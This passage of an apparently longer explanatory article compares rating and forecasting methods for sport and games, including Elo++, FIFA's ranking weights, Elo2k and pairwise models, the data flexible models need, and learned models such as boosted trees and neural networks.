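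Suppose a player has won every game, all of them recent and against opponents with the same rating. If we hold the opponents' ratings fixed and ignore the colours, the fit with the penalty puts the player about 48 points above them after two wins and about 200 points above them after 20. Without the penalty, the fitted rating would be infinite in both cases, because a higher rating always makes an unbroken run of wins more probable. Real data can include perfect records too, as when Tonga's national soccer team won all three of its matches in one set of results from 2018 to 2021.

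Apart from the ratings themselves, Sismanis tuned only two constants by cross-validation, λ (0.77) and White's bonus (about 35 Elo points). Sismanis reports that Elo++ beat Elo, Glicko and every other system in the contest, with an error of 0.694 on the contest's measure. The paper doesn't give plain Elo's error, so it is hard to tell how much Elo++ improved on it.

Sismanis submitted the winning entry within the first four weeks and abandoned the approach soon afterwards. Its leaderboard score didn't match Sismanis's own tests, so a more complicated model seemed necessary. The more complicated models, which had a weaker penalty, did worse. Many other entrants also did very well on the small public sample and then badly on the games that counted.

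### FIFA's weights put to the test

FIFA's ranking of men's national teams sets K between 5 and 60, depending on the importance of the match. To a forecaster, a larger K means that a match is better evidence of how strong the teams are. Szczecinski and Roatis (2022), in *FIFA ranking*, checked whether the results bear this out, using 2,964 matches between June 2018 and October 2021. They ran several versions of the formula through the matches in order and scored the forecasts on the second half:

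| Version | Log loss | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| FIFA's own constants | 0.951 | 50% |
| Same K of 55 for every match | 0.933 | 52% |
| Also a scale of 400 instead of 600 | 0.917 | 54% |
| Also a home bonus | 0.892 | 58% |
| Also a fitted draw parameter | 0.841 | 61% |

The first improvement could have come from removing the weights or from raising K for nearly every match, since the change did both. Szczecinski and Roatis separated these effects using another measure, the average squared error of the expected score, which was 0.1295 with FIFA's constants. Multiplying all the weights by 2.4 reduced the error to 0.1262, and so did using a K of 55 for every match. In this test, the weights neither helped nor hurt once K was large enough.

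A second test gives clearer evidence against FIFA's weights. Szczecinski and Roatis fitted all the ratings at once and forecast each match from ratings fitted to all the other matches. The log loss was 0.960 with FIFA's weights and 0.948 with equal weights. They then used an algorithm to choose the weight of each type of match. FIFA counts a World Cup quarter-final 12 times as much as a minor friendly, but the fitted weights were all between 0.7 and 1.2 times the weight of a minor friendly, and the log loss stayed at 0.948.

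This second test uses later matches to help forecast earlier ones, which is usually a mistake, but every version had the same advantage. The fitted weights were also tuned on the matches used to score them, and they still didn't help. The evidence is thin only for the biggest events. The data include just 64 World Cup matches, all from the summer of 2018, which isn't enough to determine the right weight for a World Cup final.

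Some of the gain from a larger K may be temporary. FIFA's starting ratings came from the old system, and a larger K corrects them faster. Szczecinski and Roatis warn that a smaller K could do better in the long run, and that the advantage of the 400 scale should also fade.

The home bonus and the draw parameter are on firmer ground, because simple counting gives nearly the same values as the full fit. When one side played in its own country, it won 51% of the matches, drew 22% and lost 27%. Szczecinski and Roatis used two short formulas:

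home bonus = log₁₀(wins / losses), draw parameter = draws / √(wins × losses)

The first gives 0.28, in units of the rating scale, compared with 0.3 from the full fit. In the second test, constants from counting gave a log loss of 0.868, compared with 0.860 for the best fitted constants. With Elo's own treatment of draws, the fitted home bonus equalled about 80 points on the chess scale, so the experts who chose 100 points had guessed well.

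The experts did worse with the margin of victory. Szczecinski and Roatis tested the same multiplier as in the Oracle tutorial, with draws counting as much as one-goal wins. It didn't improve the forecasts, since the log loss was 0.949 with it and 0.948 without it. Fitted weights reduced the log loss to 0.937 and differed greatly from the experts' weights. A one-goal win got only 0.3 times the weight of a draw, and a win needed a margin of four goals to count as much as a draw. With the home bonus and draw parameter in place, fitted margin weights improved the log loss from 0.860 to 0.852. A Poisson goals model with a single rating per team reached 0.845, but Szczecinski and Roatis doubt that this last gain justifies replacing the whole formula.

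In later work, Szczecinski concluded that most of these gains had come from the step that turns ratings into probabilities, and little from better ratings. The evidence is a simulation of 30 players with known strengths. With plain Elo ratings and K = 20, Elo's implied draw model gave a log loss of 1.118. Fitting only the conversion to probabilities reduced it to 0.987. Also using the correct model of draws and home advantage to compute the ratings reduced it only slightly further, to 0.984, and using the players' true strengths gave 0.976.

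### Why an official body might keep the weaker formula

FIFA uses its ranking to decide which teams to keep apart in the World Cup draw. This gives teams a reason to care about every point, so the formula affects how they behave, whereas a forecaster's formula does not. *Dynamic Network 3 -- 0 FIFA Rankings* (2018) calls FIFA's previous formula, used from 2006 to 2018, "exploitable" in its subtitle. A win earned 3 points, multiplied by the importance of the match, by 200 minus the opponent's rank, and by a factor for the strength of the continents. Without the last factor, a win over the 50th-ranked team was worth 3 × 1 × 150 = 450 points in a friendly and 1,125 in a World Cup qualifier. Because FIFA averaged the points over the matches a team had played in a year, a team averaging 600 could lower its rating by winning that friendly.

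In the current formula, a win always adds points and a defeat in a friendly takes away few, so coaches can try out new players at little risk. This is a good reason to give friendlies a low weight, even if they are as informative as other matches. A forecaster who fits the weights to past results will not discover this reason, because the data contain only matches that teams chose to play under the old incentives.

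But each rule that FIFA adds to improve incentives can distort the ranking and create a need for further rules. FIFA's formula takes no points from a team that loses in a knockout round. Szczecinski and Roatis think this is probably because the weights are as high as 60, so a team could otherwise lose a lot of points by reaching a semi-final and losing it. In October 2021 Belgium was first in the ranking, 12 points ahead of Brazil. The rule had saved it 85 points after four defeats, two against France and two against Italy. Without the rule, Belgium would have been third, behind Brazil and France.

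Simplicity also matters. *Dynamic Network 3 -- 0 FIFA Rankings* reports that FIFA kept the 2006 formula simple largely because people had criticised its earlier, more complicated ones. With the current formula, a fan who knows two teams' ratings and the type of match can work out on a calculator how each result would change the ratings. Szczecinski and Roatis reproduced the published ratings to within a fraction of a point, though they had to get the starting values and the category of each match from a fan website because FIFA doesn't officially publish them.

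A system like Elo++ would be much harder to follow. It refits every rating whenever new results come in, so a team could drop in the ranking because a side it beat two years ago has started losing. Someone would also have to choose which past matches to fit it to, and any team that narrowly missed a good place in the draw could dispute that choice.

These are good reasons for a fixed, published formula, but they don't justify the particular constants that FIFA chose. An organisation can fit a constant once, round it and publish it, and the formula will be as easy to recompute as before. FIFA's ranking of women's teams already has a home bonus. Volleyball's official ranking formula gives an explicit probability for each possible result, although its match weights are still "subjectively defined by experts", according to *FIVB ranking* (2024).

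Leaving out the home bonus isn't clearly fairer either, despite Holý and Černý's objection. In the results above, the home side scores about 0.62 on average. The men's formula expects 0.50 between two equally rated teams, so the host gains about three points from an average qualifier just for playing at home. These gains are cancelled by away matches over a qualifying group, but a country that hosts most of its friendlies ends up with too high a rating.

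Forecasters can use FIFA's official ratings unchanged and fit only the last step, which turns the ratings into forecasts. In Szczecinski's test on the published ratings, allowing for draws gave a log loss of 0.904. Adding a home bonus lowered it to 0.894, and fitting every constant in the last step to two years of earlier matches gave 0.891.

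## How much data a more flexible rating model needs

A rating model with several numbers per player can represent cycles, which Elo can't, but it must estimate more numbers from the same games. Tang and colleagues compared small and large rating models on eight sets of results. They concluded that Elo and its close relatives often forecast better than more flexible models, even when Elo's assumptions are false, because most players have played too few games to fit the larger ones well.

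The data cover chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, the board game renju, the video game StarCraft, and the card game Hearthstone, where the "players" are 27 types of deck. In the eighth set, LLM Arena, the players are 129 AI chatbots, and people vote for the better of two answers.

### Do real results fit the Bradley-Terry model?

The Bradley-Terry model behind Elo assumes that every player has a fixed strength and that only the difference in strength matters. Tang and colleagues checked this with a likelihood ratio test, which measures whether extra inputs improve a model's fit by more than luck would:

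1. Split the games at random into two halves, and fit ratings to the first half.
2. Fit new ratings to the second half, and note the total log loss.
3. Fit the second half again with two extra inputs calculated from the first half, and note how far the log loss drops.

If the Bradley-Terry model were true, the extra inputs would be useless, and twice the drop would exceed about 7.5 only 5% of the time. Twice the drop was 37 for tennis, 2,020 for chess and 193,411 for Go. Tang and colleagues rejected the model on all eight data sets.

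For six of the eight, though, the test is flawed because the extra inputs, the two players' first-half ratings, would hardly improve an exact fit however wrong the Bradley-Terry model was. The difference between these ratings adds nothing, because the new ratings can take any value and so can already include any contribution from the old ones. The sum adds nothing either, because Tang and colleagues listed the two players of each game in random order, so a high sum favours neither player. The huge values probably come from fits that stopped before reaching the best ratings, which happens easily with thousands of players.

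The same inputs gave no evidence against the model for Hearthstone and LLM Arena, which have few ratings to fit. For these two, Tang and colleagues switched to inputs that can represent cycles, and that version of the test is sound. They also tested all eight sets using each player's running Elo rating just before the game. With a small learning rate for those ratings, this version didn't reject the model for renju or StarCraft. With a larger one it rejected the model for all eight, but it mainly detects strengths that change over the years, as expected in sport. So there is good evidence against fixed strengths, but much less evidence that a single rating describes tennis or Go players badly at any one moment.

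### Counting the constants

Elo has one constant per player, or N for N players. The more flexible Elo2k gives player i two lists of k numbers, uᵢ and vᵢ, and forecasts that i beats j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uᵢ·vⱼ − uⱼ·vᵢ)))

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the products. With k = 1 and every v equal to 1, the expression in the exponent becomes uᵢ − uⱼ, and the model is the same as Elo's. Other values produce cycles. Take three players with these numbers:

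| Player | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | −0.495 | 0.857 |
| C | −0.495 | −0.857 |

For A against B, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.857 − (−0.495) × 0 = 0.85, which means A has a 70% chance of beating B. It also gives B a 70% chance against C, and C a 70% chance against A. Elo's best forecast for this cycle was 50% for every game.

The largest model, Pairwise, keeps a separate win rate for every pair of players. Its forecast is (5 + wins) / (10 + games), counting only earlier games between those two, so it starts at 50% and moves to 55% after one win. Tang and colleagues used Elo2k with k = 4, or eight numbers per player. A game with 1,000 players then needs the following:

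| Model | Number of constants | For 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | N | 1,000 |
| Elo2k, k = 4 | 8N | 8,000 |
| Pairwise | N(N − 1)/2 | 499,500 |

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), David Balduzzi and colleagues introduced mElo, an earlier form of Elo2k that adds the lists of numbers to an ordinary Elo rating. They applied it to eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. One version of AlphaGo won 70% of its games against a second version, the second won every game against the program Zen, and Zen won 60% against the first. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings, while mElo got all three right and came close to the real percentages. But mElo had 24 constants to describe 28 pairs of programs, so it was likely to fit closely whether or not it could forecast new games.

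Quentin Bertrand, Wojciech Czarnecki and Gauthier Gidel ran a harder test in *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) by forecasting match-ups they had held back from the fitting. Their version of Elo2k did better than Elo, especially in strongly cyclic games such as Blotto, in which each side secretly divides its troops between battlefields. Tang and colleagues object that this study used tables of average results between computer players. A sports forecaster gets single wins and losses instead, and has no results for most pairs.

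### Misspecification error and regret

Suppose a model forecasts T games in order and updates its constants after each one. Call its total log loss L. After the last game, we can look back for the one fixed set of constants that would have given the lowest total over all T games, and call that total L*. Then

L = L* + (L − L*)

Tang and colleagues call L* the misspecification error and L − L* the regret. The equation is true by definition, but useful because the two parts respond differently to model size and the amount of data. A model that contains Elo as a special case can't have a higher L* than Elo, but it usually has a higher regret because it has more to learn. With more games, the average regret per game can shrink towards zero, while the average misspecification error remains.

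The term "misspecification error" is a little loose, because L* also includes the log loss that luck causes even for forecasts that give the true probabilities. L* can also make a large model look better than it is. If every pair of players met exactly once, Pairwise constants chosen in hindsight could give each winner a 100% chance of winning, so L* would be zero and the model's entire loss would count as regret.

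To find a limit on Elo's regret, let D² be the sum, over all players, of the squared gap between a player's current rating and the best rating in hindsight. All ratings start at zero. Tang and colleagues saw no rating more than 5 units (about 870 Elo points) from zero in their data, so D² starts at 25N or less, where N is the number of players.

Each game changes two ratings by at most the learning rate η, which is K in different units. Suppose that Elo's log loss on one game is r higher than that of the hindsight ratings. Log loss is a convex function of the ratings, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, and it follows that the update reduces D² by at least 2ηr − 2η². D² can't fall below zero, so over T games these reductions add up to at most 25N:

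2η × regret − 2η²T ≤ 25N

Dividing by 2ηT gives

average regret ≤ 12.5N/(ηT) + η

The first term comes from starting with the wrong ratings, and the second comes from the noise that each update adds. Choosing K involves the same tradeoff. The best choice is η = √(12.5N/T), which limits the average regret to about 7√(N/T). Tang and colleagues prove a version for a learning rate that shrinks over time, with the same √(N/T) and a larger multiplier. Either way, quadrupling the number of games per player halves the limit.

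This argument holds even if the results don't follow the Bradley-Terry model or players' strengths change. But the limit is far too loose to use as an estimate. For tennis it is 1.4 per game, twice the log loss of giving every player a 50% chance. No similar limit exists for Elo2k, because its log loss isn't convex and gradient descent may settle on poor constants. Only experiments can show which model forecasts better on a particular set of games.

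A small model can predict better than a more flexible one, even when its assumptions are wrong, because each result informs more of its forecasts. The tennis data contain 190,230 matches between 7,245 players, who form 26 million possible pairs. In Elo, one match changes both players' ratings and therefore their forecasts against everybody else, whereas in Pairwise it changes only the forecast for a rematch. Over 99% of the pairs never met, and Pairwise gives all of them 50%, even a champion against a beginner. Elo's forecast for that match may be a few percentage points off because strength isn't a single number, but this error is much smaller than the error from forecasting 50%.

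### What happened on real games

Tang and colleagues report these average log losses, ordered from the fewest games per player to the most. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, tracks how uncertain each rating is, as Glicko does.

| Data set | Games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
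| Tennis | 52 | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| LLM Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Tennis and Hearthstone fit the theory well. In tennis, models with fewer constants predict better, and Pairwise is hardly better than a coin toss. In Hearthstone, thousands of games per deck type are enough to learn about individual match-ups, and both flexible models beat Elo. LLM Arena has even more games per player, but even the best Elo2k constants, chosen in hindsight, are hardly better than the best Elo ratings, so the extra data gives Elo2k little advantage.

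Chess and Go fit less well. Tang and colleagues count them among the games where simple ratings win, but Elo2k slightly beats plain Elo in both, by 0.0004 in chess and 0.0071 in Go. TrueSkill beats both Elo and Elo2k, possibly because Tang and colleagues shrank Elo's learning rate as the total number of games grew, so the ratings of late newcomers moved slowly. TrueSkill gives newcomers large updates whenever they arrive. These were online games with hundreds of thousands of players, so newcomers must have been common.

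The comparison puts flexible models at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the score averages log loss from the first game onward, so it includes the period when a large model has learned almost nothing. Someone with 20 years of results cares only about forecasting the next game. Second, Tang and colleagues started each of Elo2k's numbers at a random value between 0 and 0.1, and the size of each update depends on the values of the other numbers. At the same learning rate, an early game moves an Elo2k forecast only about 3% as far as it moves an Elo forecast. Tuning can compensate with a higher learning rate, but some of Elo2k's regret may come from this slow start rather than from the number of constants.

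Thorrez's *EsportsBench* avoids both problems. It compared 11 rating systems on 20 professional video games, tuning each system on the earlier years and scoring it only on the final year, which ended in March 2024. One of the systems, mElo, adds extra numbers to an ordinary Elo rating. Averaged over the 20 games, Elo and mElo had the same log loss, 0.6083, so the extra numbers neither helped nor hurt overall.

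Glicko-2 averaged 0.6004 and beat Elo in all 20 games. Most competitors in these data appear only a few times, and for them a system gains more from tracking how uncertain a rating is than from looking for cycles. Part of Glicko-2's lead may come from processing each week's results together, while most of the other systems updated after every match.

### Simulated leagues

Real data sets differ in more than the number of games per player, so Tang and colleagues isolated its effect by simulating leagues of 100 and 1,000 players whose win probabilities don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. In one kind of league, the better player wins 60% of the time, however large the gap in rank. In another, the better player's chance of winning is drawn at random between 50% and 100% for each pair. They simulated 100,000 games between random opponents in each league, which is 2,000 games per player in the small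 leagues and 200 in the large ones.

With 1,000 players, Elo did well and the regret of the larger models was still high. For Pairwise, this was because about four in five pairs had never met by the end. With 100 players, each pair had met about 20 times, and Elo2k or Pairwise could overtake Elo in leagues where the best Elo ratings fitted poorly.

Tang and colleagues also let the win probabilities drift during the simulation and matched players with opponents of similar rank, as online games do. Elo still did reasonably well, while Elo2k became much worse. Changing strengths worsen the shortage of data because old games become outdated before a large model has learned from them.

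All these leagues had a clear order from best to worst, with the higher-ranked player favoured in every match, so they test Elo on strengths that don't add up but not on cycles, the main reason for using Elo2k. To test cycles, Tang and colleagues generated games from tables of results for Blotto and AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft. With enough games, Elo2k beat Elo on AlphaStar and on the larger version of Blotto. It also beat Elo on pooled data from eight chess variants, restricted to people who had played at least 10,000 games. A single rating fits such players badly because someone can be excellent at one variant and poor at another.

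From their plots, Tang and colleagues estimate that flexible models typically struggle until the data contains about 1,000 games per player. Each game involves two players, so each player would have to play about 2,000. A Premier League team plays 38 league matches a season and would need more than 50 seasons to reach that number. The threshold depends on how badly a single rating fits the game, how fast strengths change, and how well the larger model is designed and tuned. In Go, Elo2k was already slightly ahead with 60 games per player.

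### What more games cannot fix

Even with unlimited data, Elo keeps its misspecification error, and the schedule affects how large that error is. In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) study Elo when players' real advantages over each other don't add up as it assumes. If the chances of winning and the mix of pairings stay constant, exactly one set of ratings makes the expected rating changes cancel out, and that set also fits the results best. But they prove that a different mix of pairings can lead to different final ratings for the same players.

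Tang and colleagues give an example with five players and no cycles, in which only four of the ten possible pairings take place. Player 2 almost always loses to player 1 and beats player 4 in 70% of their games. Player 4 is almost level with player 5. Player 3 plays only player 5 and wins 99% of the time. With unlimited data, Elo puts player 3 about 645 points above player 2 and forecasts that player 2 would win 2% of games between them, when the true figure is 60%.

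Elo's forecasts are perfect for all four pairings that take place, so its log loss doesn't reveal errors in its forecasts for other pairings. This matters in sports where teams mostly play within their own league or region and then meet outsiders at a big tournament, because a low log loss on the regular schedule is weak evidence that the model will forecast those matches well.

### Later attempts to model cycles

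One way to reduce the data a flexible model needs is to limit its complexity. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) gives every pair of players its own advantage, as Pairwise does, but limits the complexity of the whole table of advantages. The limit, called a nuclear norm constraint, favours tables that a few underlying patterns can explain, so results between some players help to forecast games between others. Lee and Chen chose how strict to make the limit by testing forecasts on held-out matches.

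They prove that the average squared error of the estimated probabilities is at most proportional to C/√m, where C measures how complex the model is allowed to be and m is roughly the number of different opponents per player. They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate in general. So even a well-designed flexible model needs four times as many opponents per player to halve this limit on its error.

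On professional StarCraft II matches, the model picked 76.6% of winners, against 71.3% for the Bradley-Terry model, although only 1.9% of the pairs in the training data had ever met. On men's tennis, it picked 65.2%, slightly fewer than Bradley-Terry's 65.8%. The number of opponents can't explain this difference, because the average player in the training data had about 37 opponents in StarCraft and 46 in tennis. Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft produces more cycles because players can choose between very different units and strategies.

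The StarCraft gain is the best evidence so far for a flexible model on sparse data, but it comes from a random split of matches played between 2010 and 2016, and neither model used the dates. Suppose a player improved a lot during those years, losing to one group of opponents early on and beating equally good ones later. A model without dates can fit this as a special advantage over the second group, and this error improves its score on a random split because the test set contains matches from the same periods. Tests that kept StarCraft games in chronological order showed no such gain. Elo2k did worse than Elo on Tang and colleagues' data, and in Thorrez's comparison mElo had a log loss of 0.4225 against Elo's 0.4230. Those studies used different flexible models, so it would be worth testing Lee and Chen's model on matches later than those it was trained on.

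*Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (Clegg and Cartlidge, 2025) did use later matches. It represents recent tennis results as a graph in which an arrow links two players who have met, and the arrow's direction shows who won more games in their matches. A neural network then forecasts a match from the arrows connected to the two players and to their past opponents. On 12,052 matches from 2022 to 2025, the network had a Brier score of 0.214, the same as Weighted Elo, whose updates depend on the share of games won.

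A weighted combination of the two forecasts scored 0.2113, against 0.2130 for Weighted Elo after the same kind of recalibration. The network's forecast therefore contained information that the rating lacked, but apparently not about cycles. The improvement was largest for players with no opponents in common, where no local cycle existed. When a pair's past meetings favoured one player and Weighted Elo favoured the other, the record of those meetings didn't improve the forecast.

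Clegg and Cartlidge found cycles in the tennis results of about 12% of the relevant groups of three men and 14% of the groups of three women. But if three equally good players all play each other once, luck alone produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Most pairs in these data had met only once, so a count of cycles can't show that the players' styles caused them.

Unlike Elo2k, the network has no constants for individual players. It learns one rule for reading the map from everybody's matches, including, once they have been played, the 58% of test matches between players who had never met. A home bonus or a penalty for short rest can also be fitted to everybody's matches. A tennis player's 52 matches are little evidence for eight personal constants, but 190,230 matches are plenty for one constant that all players share. The poor results of Elo2k and Pairwise are therefore no evidence against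 learned models that add shared features to a rating.

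## How learned models find useful features and nonlinear effects

Logistic regression is the simplest learned model that adds shared features to a rating. It learns one weight for each input and nothing else. In the regression that Rezaei and Samadi fitted to international soccer, the chances of an away win and a home win are related by

ln(P(away) / P(home)) = −0.778 − 0.00629 × rating lead + 0.670 × neutral

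where the rating lead is the home side's and "neutral" is 1 on neutral ground and 0 otherwise. The left side is a log-odds, the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, and each input adds a fixed amount to it. Moving a match to neutral ground adds 0.670, as much as taking 0.670/0.00629, or 107, rating points from the home side. The experts who designed the ratings had put home advantage at 100 points.

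The weights are the same for every match. An extra 100 rating points multiplies the odds of a home win against an away win by 1.9, whether the lead grows from 0 to 100 or from 400 to 500. If days of rest were an input, the tenth day would count as much as the third, although the third probably matters much more to a tired player. A person can add a nonlinear effect by hand, for example by capping rest at seven days, but then the data determine only the size of the effect, not its shape.

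### Decision trees

A decision tree picks its own thresholds. The algorithm tries every threshold on every input, divides the matches into two groups, and forecasts each group's own home-win rate. It keeps the split that reduces log loss most and then repeats the search inside each group. Suppose the home side won 454 of 1,000 matches, so that forecasting 45.4% every time gives a total log loss of 688.9. Two possible splits, with invented figures, compare like this:

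| Question | Home wins if yes | Home wins if no | Drop in total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the home side lead by over 100 rating points? | 60 of 100 | 394 of 900 | 4.8 |
| Have the visitors had four days of rest? | 222 of 500 | 232 of 500 | 0.2 |

The algorithm chooses the split on rating. The split on rest is worse than it looks, because even a useless question lowers the total by 0.5 on average through luck. The best of several hundred useless questions lowers it by much more, so a tree that keeps splitting will soon be fitting chance patterns. The usual safeguards are to limit the number of splits and to check the forecasts on later matches.

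Trees can also find interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. As a hypothetical example, suppose that short rest hurts visiting teams only after a long trip, and that the four kinds of match below are equally common.

| Visitors | True chance of an away win | Best forecast from a sum of two terms |
|---|---|---|
| Short trip, rested | 30% | 32.6% |
| Short trip, tired | 30% | 27.4% |
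| Long trip, rested | 30% | 27.4% |
| Long trip, tired | 20% | 22.6% |

A logistic regression with one weight for travel and one for rest gets all four figures wrong, no matter how many matches it learns from. A tree can split on travel first and then split only the long trips by rest. With enough matches, this gives the true figures. An expert could get the same result by adding a third term for tired teams on long trips.

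A test for this effect alone would need about 2,200 matches, or nearly six Premier League seasons, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from luck at the usual 5% level. A tree needs more because it searches through many other combinations at the same time. Real schedules would also require more matches, because tired teams on long trips are rarer than one match in four.

### Gradient-boosted trees

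A single tree forecasts in steps. In the example above, it gives a lead of 101 points and a lead of 300 the same chance until another split separates them. Gradient boosting adds up hundreds of small trees instead, and fits each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. One step works like this:

1. Start with the overall home-win rate, 45.4%. As log-odds this is ln(0.454/0.546) = −0.185.
2. Calculate the error for every match, which is 1 − 0.454 = 0.546 after a home win and −0.454 after any other result.
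3. Fit a small tree to these errors. Suppose that one of its leaves, as the final groups are called, contains the 100 matches with a large rating lead, of which the home side won 60. The average error there is 0.60 − 0.454 = 0.146.
4. Convert the error to log-odds by dividing it by p(1 − p), here 0.454 × 0.546 = 0.248. The leaf's value is 0.59.
5. Add only a tenth of that value, because the learning rate is 0.1. The log-odds rise to −0.126, and the forecast for these matches moves from 45.4% to 46.9%.

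The next tree starts from the group's new average error of 0.131. If it formed the same group, the forecast would rise to 48.2%, and after 20 such trees it would be about 58%. In practice, each tree groups the matches differently, so the small steps limit the influence of any one accidental grouping. Elo also multiplies an error by a small constant, but its correction changes two players' ratings, while a leaf's correction changes the forecast for every match that fits the leaf's description.

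XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, also shrinks the values of small leaves. By default, it adds 1 to the sum of p(1 − p) over the leaf's matches before dividing. This lowers the value of the leaf with 100 matches only from 0.59 to 0.57, but it lowers the value of a leaf with two matches, both home wins, from 2.20 to 0.73. The penalty in Elo++ had a similar effect on players with few games.

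Rezaei and Samadi's XGBoost model ran for 400 rounds with a learning rate of 0.05. Each round added one tree per outcome, with up to 16 leaves, so the model could contain 19,200 leaf values. Their simplest regression had six constants. These are the scores on the 128 matches of the 2018 and 2022 World Cups:

| Model | RPS | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on rating lead and venue | 0.219 | 65 |
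| Logistic regression with recent form added | 0.217 | 67 |
| XGBoost | 0.215 | 68 |
| Poisson model of goals | 0.212 | 66 |
| Average of the four forecasts | 0.209 | 70 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that the trees gained little from the ratings and recent form that a regression had missed. This isn't surprising, because the logistic curve already has roughly the right shape for a rating lead, while trees have to approximate it with many small steps. A tree's forecast also stops changing with the lead once the lead exceeds the largest in the training data. Trees should gain more from inputs whose effects curve or combine in ways nobody has put into a formula.

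### What feature importance measures

People still design most of the inputs that these models choose from. For *Evaluating Soccer Match Prediction Models* (2023), Yeung, Bunker and colleagues collected 205 features that earlier researchers had built, mostly from dates and scores alone. The features included Elo ratings, goals in each of the last nine matches, days since the previous match, and the points gap to the top and bottom teams in the table. To narrow the list, Yeung and colleagues ranked each feature with four statistical filters, which measure how closely a feature is related to the result, and took the median of its four ranks.

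After fitting a model, researchers usually ask which inputs it relied on. There are three common measures:

- Split gain adds up the drop in log loss from every split on a feature, like the 4.8 for the rating lead above. It is cheap, but it uses the training matches, so it rewards overfitting. It also favours features with many distinct values, which give the algorithm more thresholds to try.
- Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values between matches and measures how much worse the forecasts become. It can use matches that the model never saw in training.
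- Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a joint venture, divide a forecast among its inputs. They average what each feature adds over every order in which the features could be added.

For example, suppose a model forecasts 45% with neither input, 60% with the rating lead alone, 47% with rest alone and 64% with both. The rating lead adds 15 points if it comes first and 17 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 16. Rest adds 2 or 4, so its value is 3. The two values add up to the 19 points between 45% and 64%.

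All three measures can mislead when features overlap, and different ratings of the same team overlap heavily. Suppose an Elo difference and a pi-rating difference contain exactly the same information, so that using either or both reduces log loss by 0.08. Split gain then goes to whichever rating the algorithm happened to use. If it used only Elo, shuffling the pi-ratings doesn't change the log loss, so they look worthless. Shapley values, applied to the reduction in log loss, give each rating 0.04. With six such ratings, each would get 0.013, and a feature worth 0.015 that measures rest between matches would rank first, even though the ratings together reduce log loss about five times as much.

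This happens with real data too. Rezaei and Samadi warn that the rating gaps between two teams in successive months are usually so similar that including each gap as a separate feature can make a model unstable. It is safer to shuffle or remove all the ratings together and report one importance score for the group. Shuffling them one at a time also creates impossible matches, in which a team is among the best by one rating and among the worst by another.

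A feature can be important for prediction without being a cause of winning, so a coach can't use importance scores to decide what to change. For example, strong clubs play in midweek European competitions, so a model without good ratings of team strength might learn that teams with little rest tend to win, even though less rest wouldn't make a team stronger. Measuring the effect of rest would require comparing similar teams whose rest differed for reasons unrelated to their strength, such as a postponed match.

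### Neural networks

A neural network builds new features out of its inputs. Each unit in its hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and bends it, often by replacing negative values with zero. The next layer treats the results as inputs of its own. In the travel example, one unit is enough to represent the interaction:

max(0, long trip + tired − 1)

If each input is either 1 or 0, this equals 1 for tired teams on long trips and 0 for all other teams. Nobody has to write that unit by hand, because training starts from random weights and adjusts them all by gradient descent, the method behind the Elo update. But a network with eight inputs, 32 hidden units and three outcomes has 387 weights to learn, whereas Rezaei and Samadi's regression on eight inputs has 18 constants.

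Neural networks have been most successful with images, sound and text, where the same patterns recur in many places. An edge looks much the same anywhere in a photograph, so a network can learn about edges from every part of every picture. The columns of a match table don't share patterns in this way, because a rating lead, a distance and a number of rest days each have their own scale and meaning. Networks also tend to learn smooth curves, so they fit sharp thresholds less easily than decision trees do, and irrelevant columns harm their predictions more. With a few thousand matches, these weaknesses have usually outweighed the networks' flexibility.

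Yeung and colleagues tried to have a network learn its own measure of form. For each team's last five matches, they supplied the goals scored and conceded, the opponent's recent goal difference, the venue and an identity number for the team. A Transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, summarised these matches, and a smaller network turned the summary into probabilities. They report that it beat every published model from a 2017 soccer contest on their validation matches, but they also used those matches to choose the network's settings, which inflates its score.

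Results on ready-made ratings are less favourable to networks. Bunker and colleagues list an RPS of 0.1956 for TabNet, a network designed for tables, and 0.1925 for CatBoost, a form of boosted trees, both using pi-ratings. The two models had identical accuracy, so the trees have at most a small advantage.

Rezaei and Samadi used a small network to forecast each team's Elo rating a month ahead. Replacing current ratings with these forecasts raised the RPS of their Poisson model from 0.212 to 0.214. They also tried standard time-series models. For 30 of 47 teams, the selection procedure chose a random walk, in which a rating's past movements don't help predict the next one. So forecasting a team's next rating seems to add nothing useful to its current one. Rezaei and Samadi still conclude that recent rating history helps, but they base this on the four models whose unusually low scores need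 checking.

On tabular data in general, well-tuned neural networks had caught up with boosted trees by 2025. *TabArena* (2025) ranks learning methods by Elo, treating each data set as a game between them. When several versions of each method were tuned and averaged, the neural network RealMLP had a rating of 1,569 and LightGBM, the best of the boosted trees, had 1,532. A 37-point lead means an expected win rate of about 55%, and the uncertainty ranges of the two ratings overlap. RealMLP took about 16 times as long to train as LightGBM.

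### Pretrained table models

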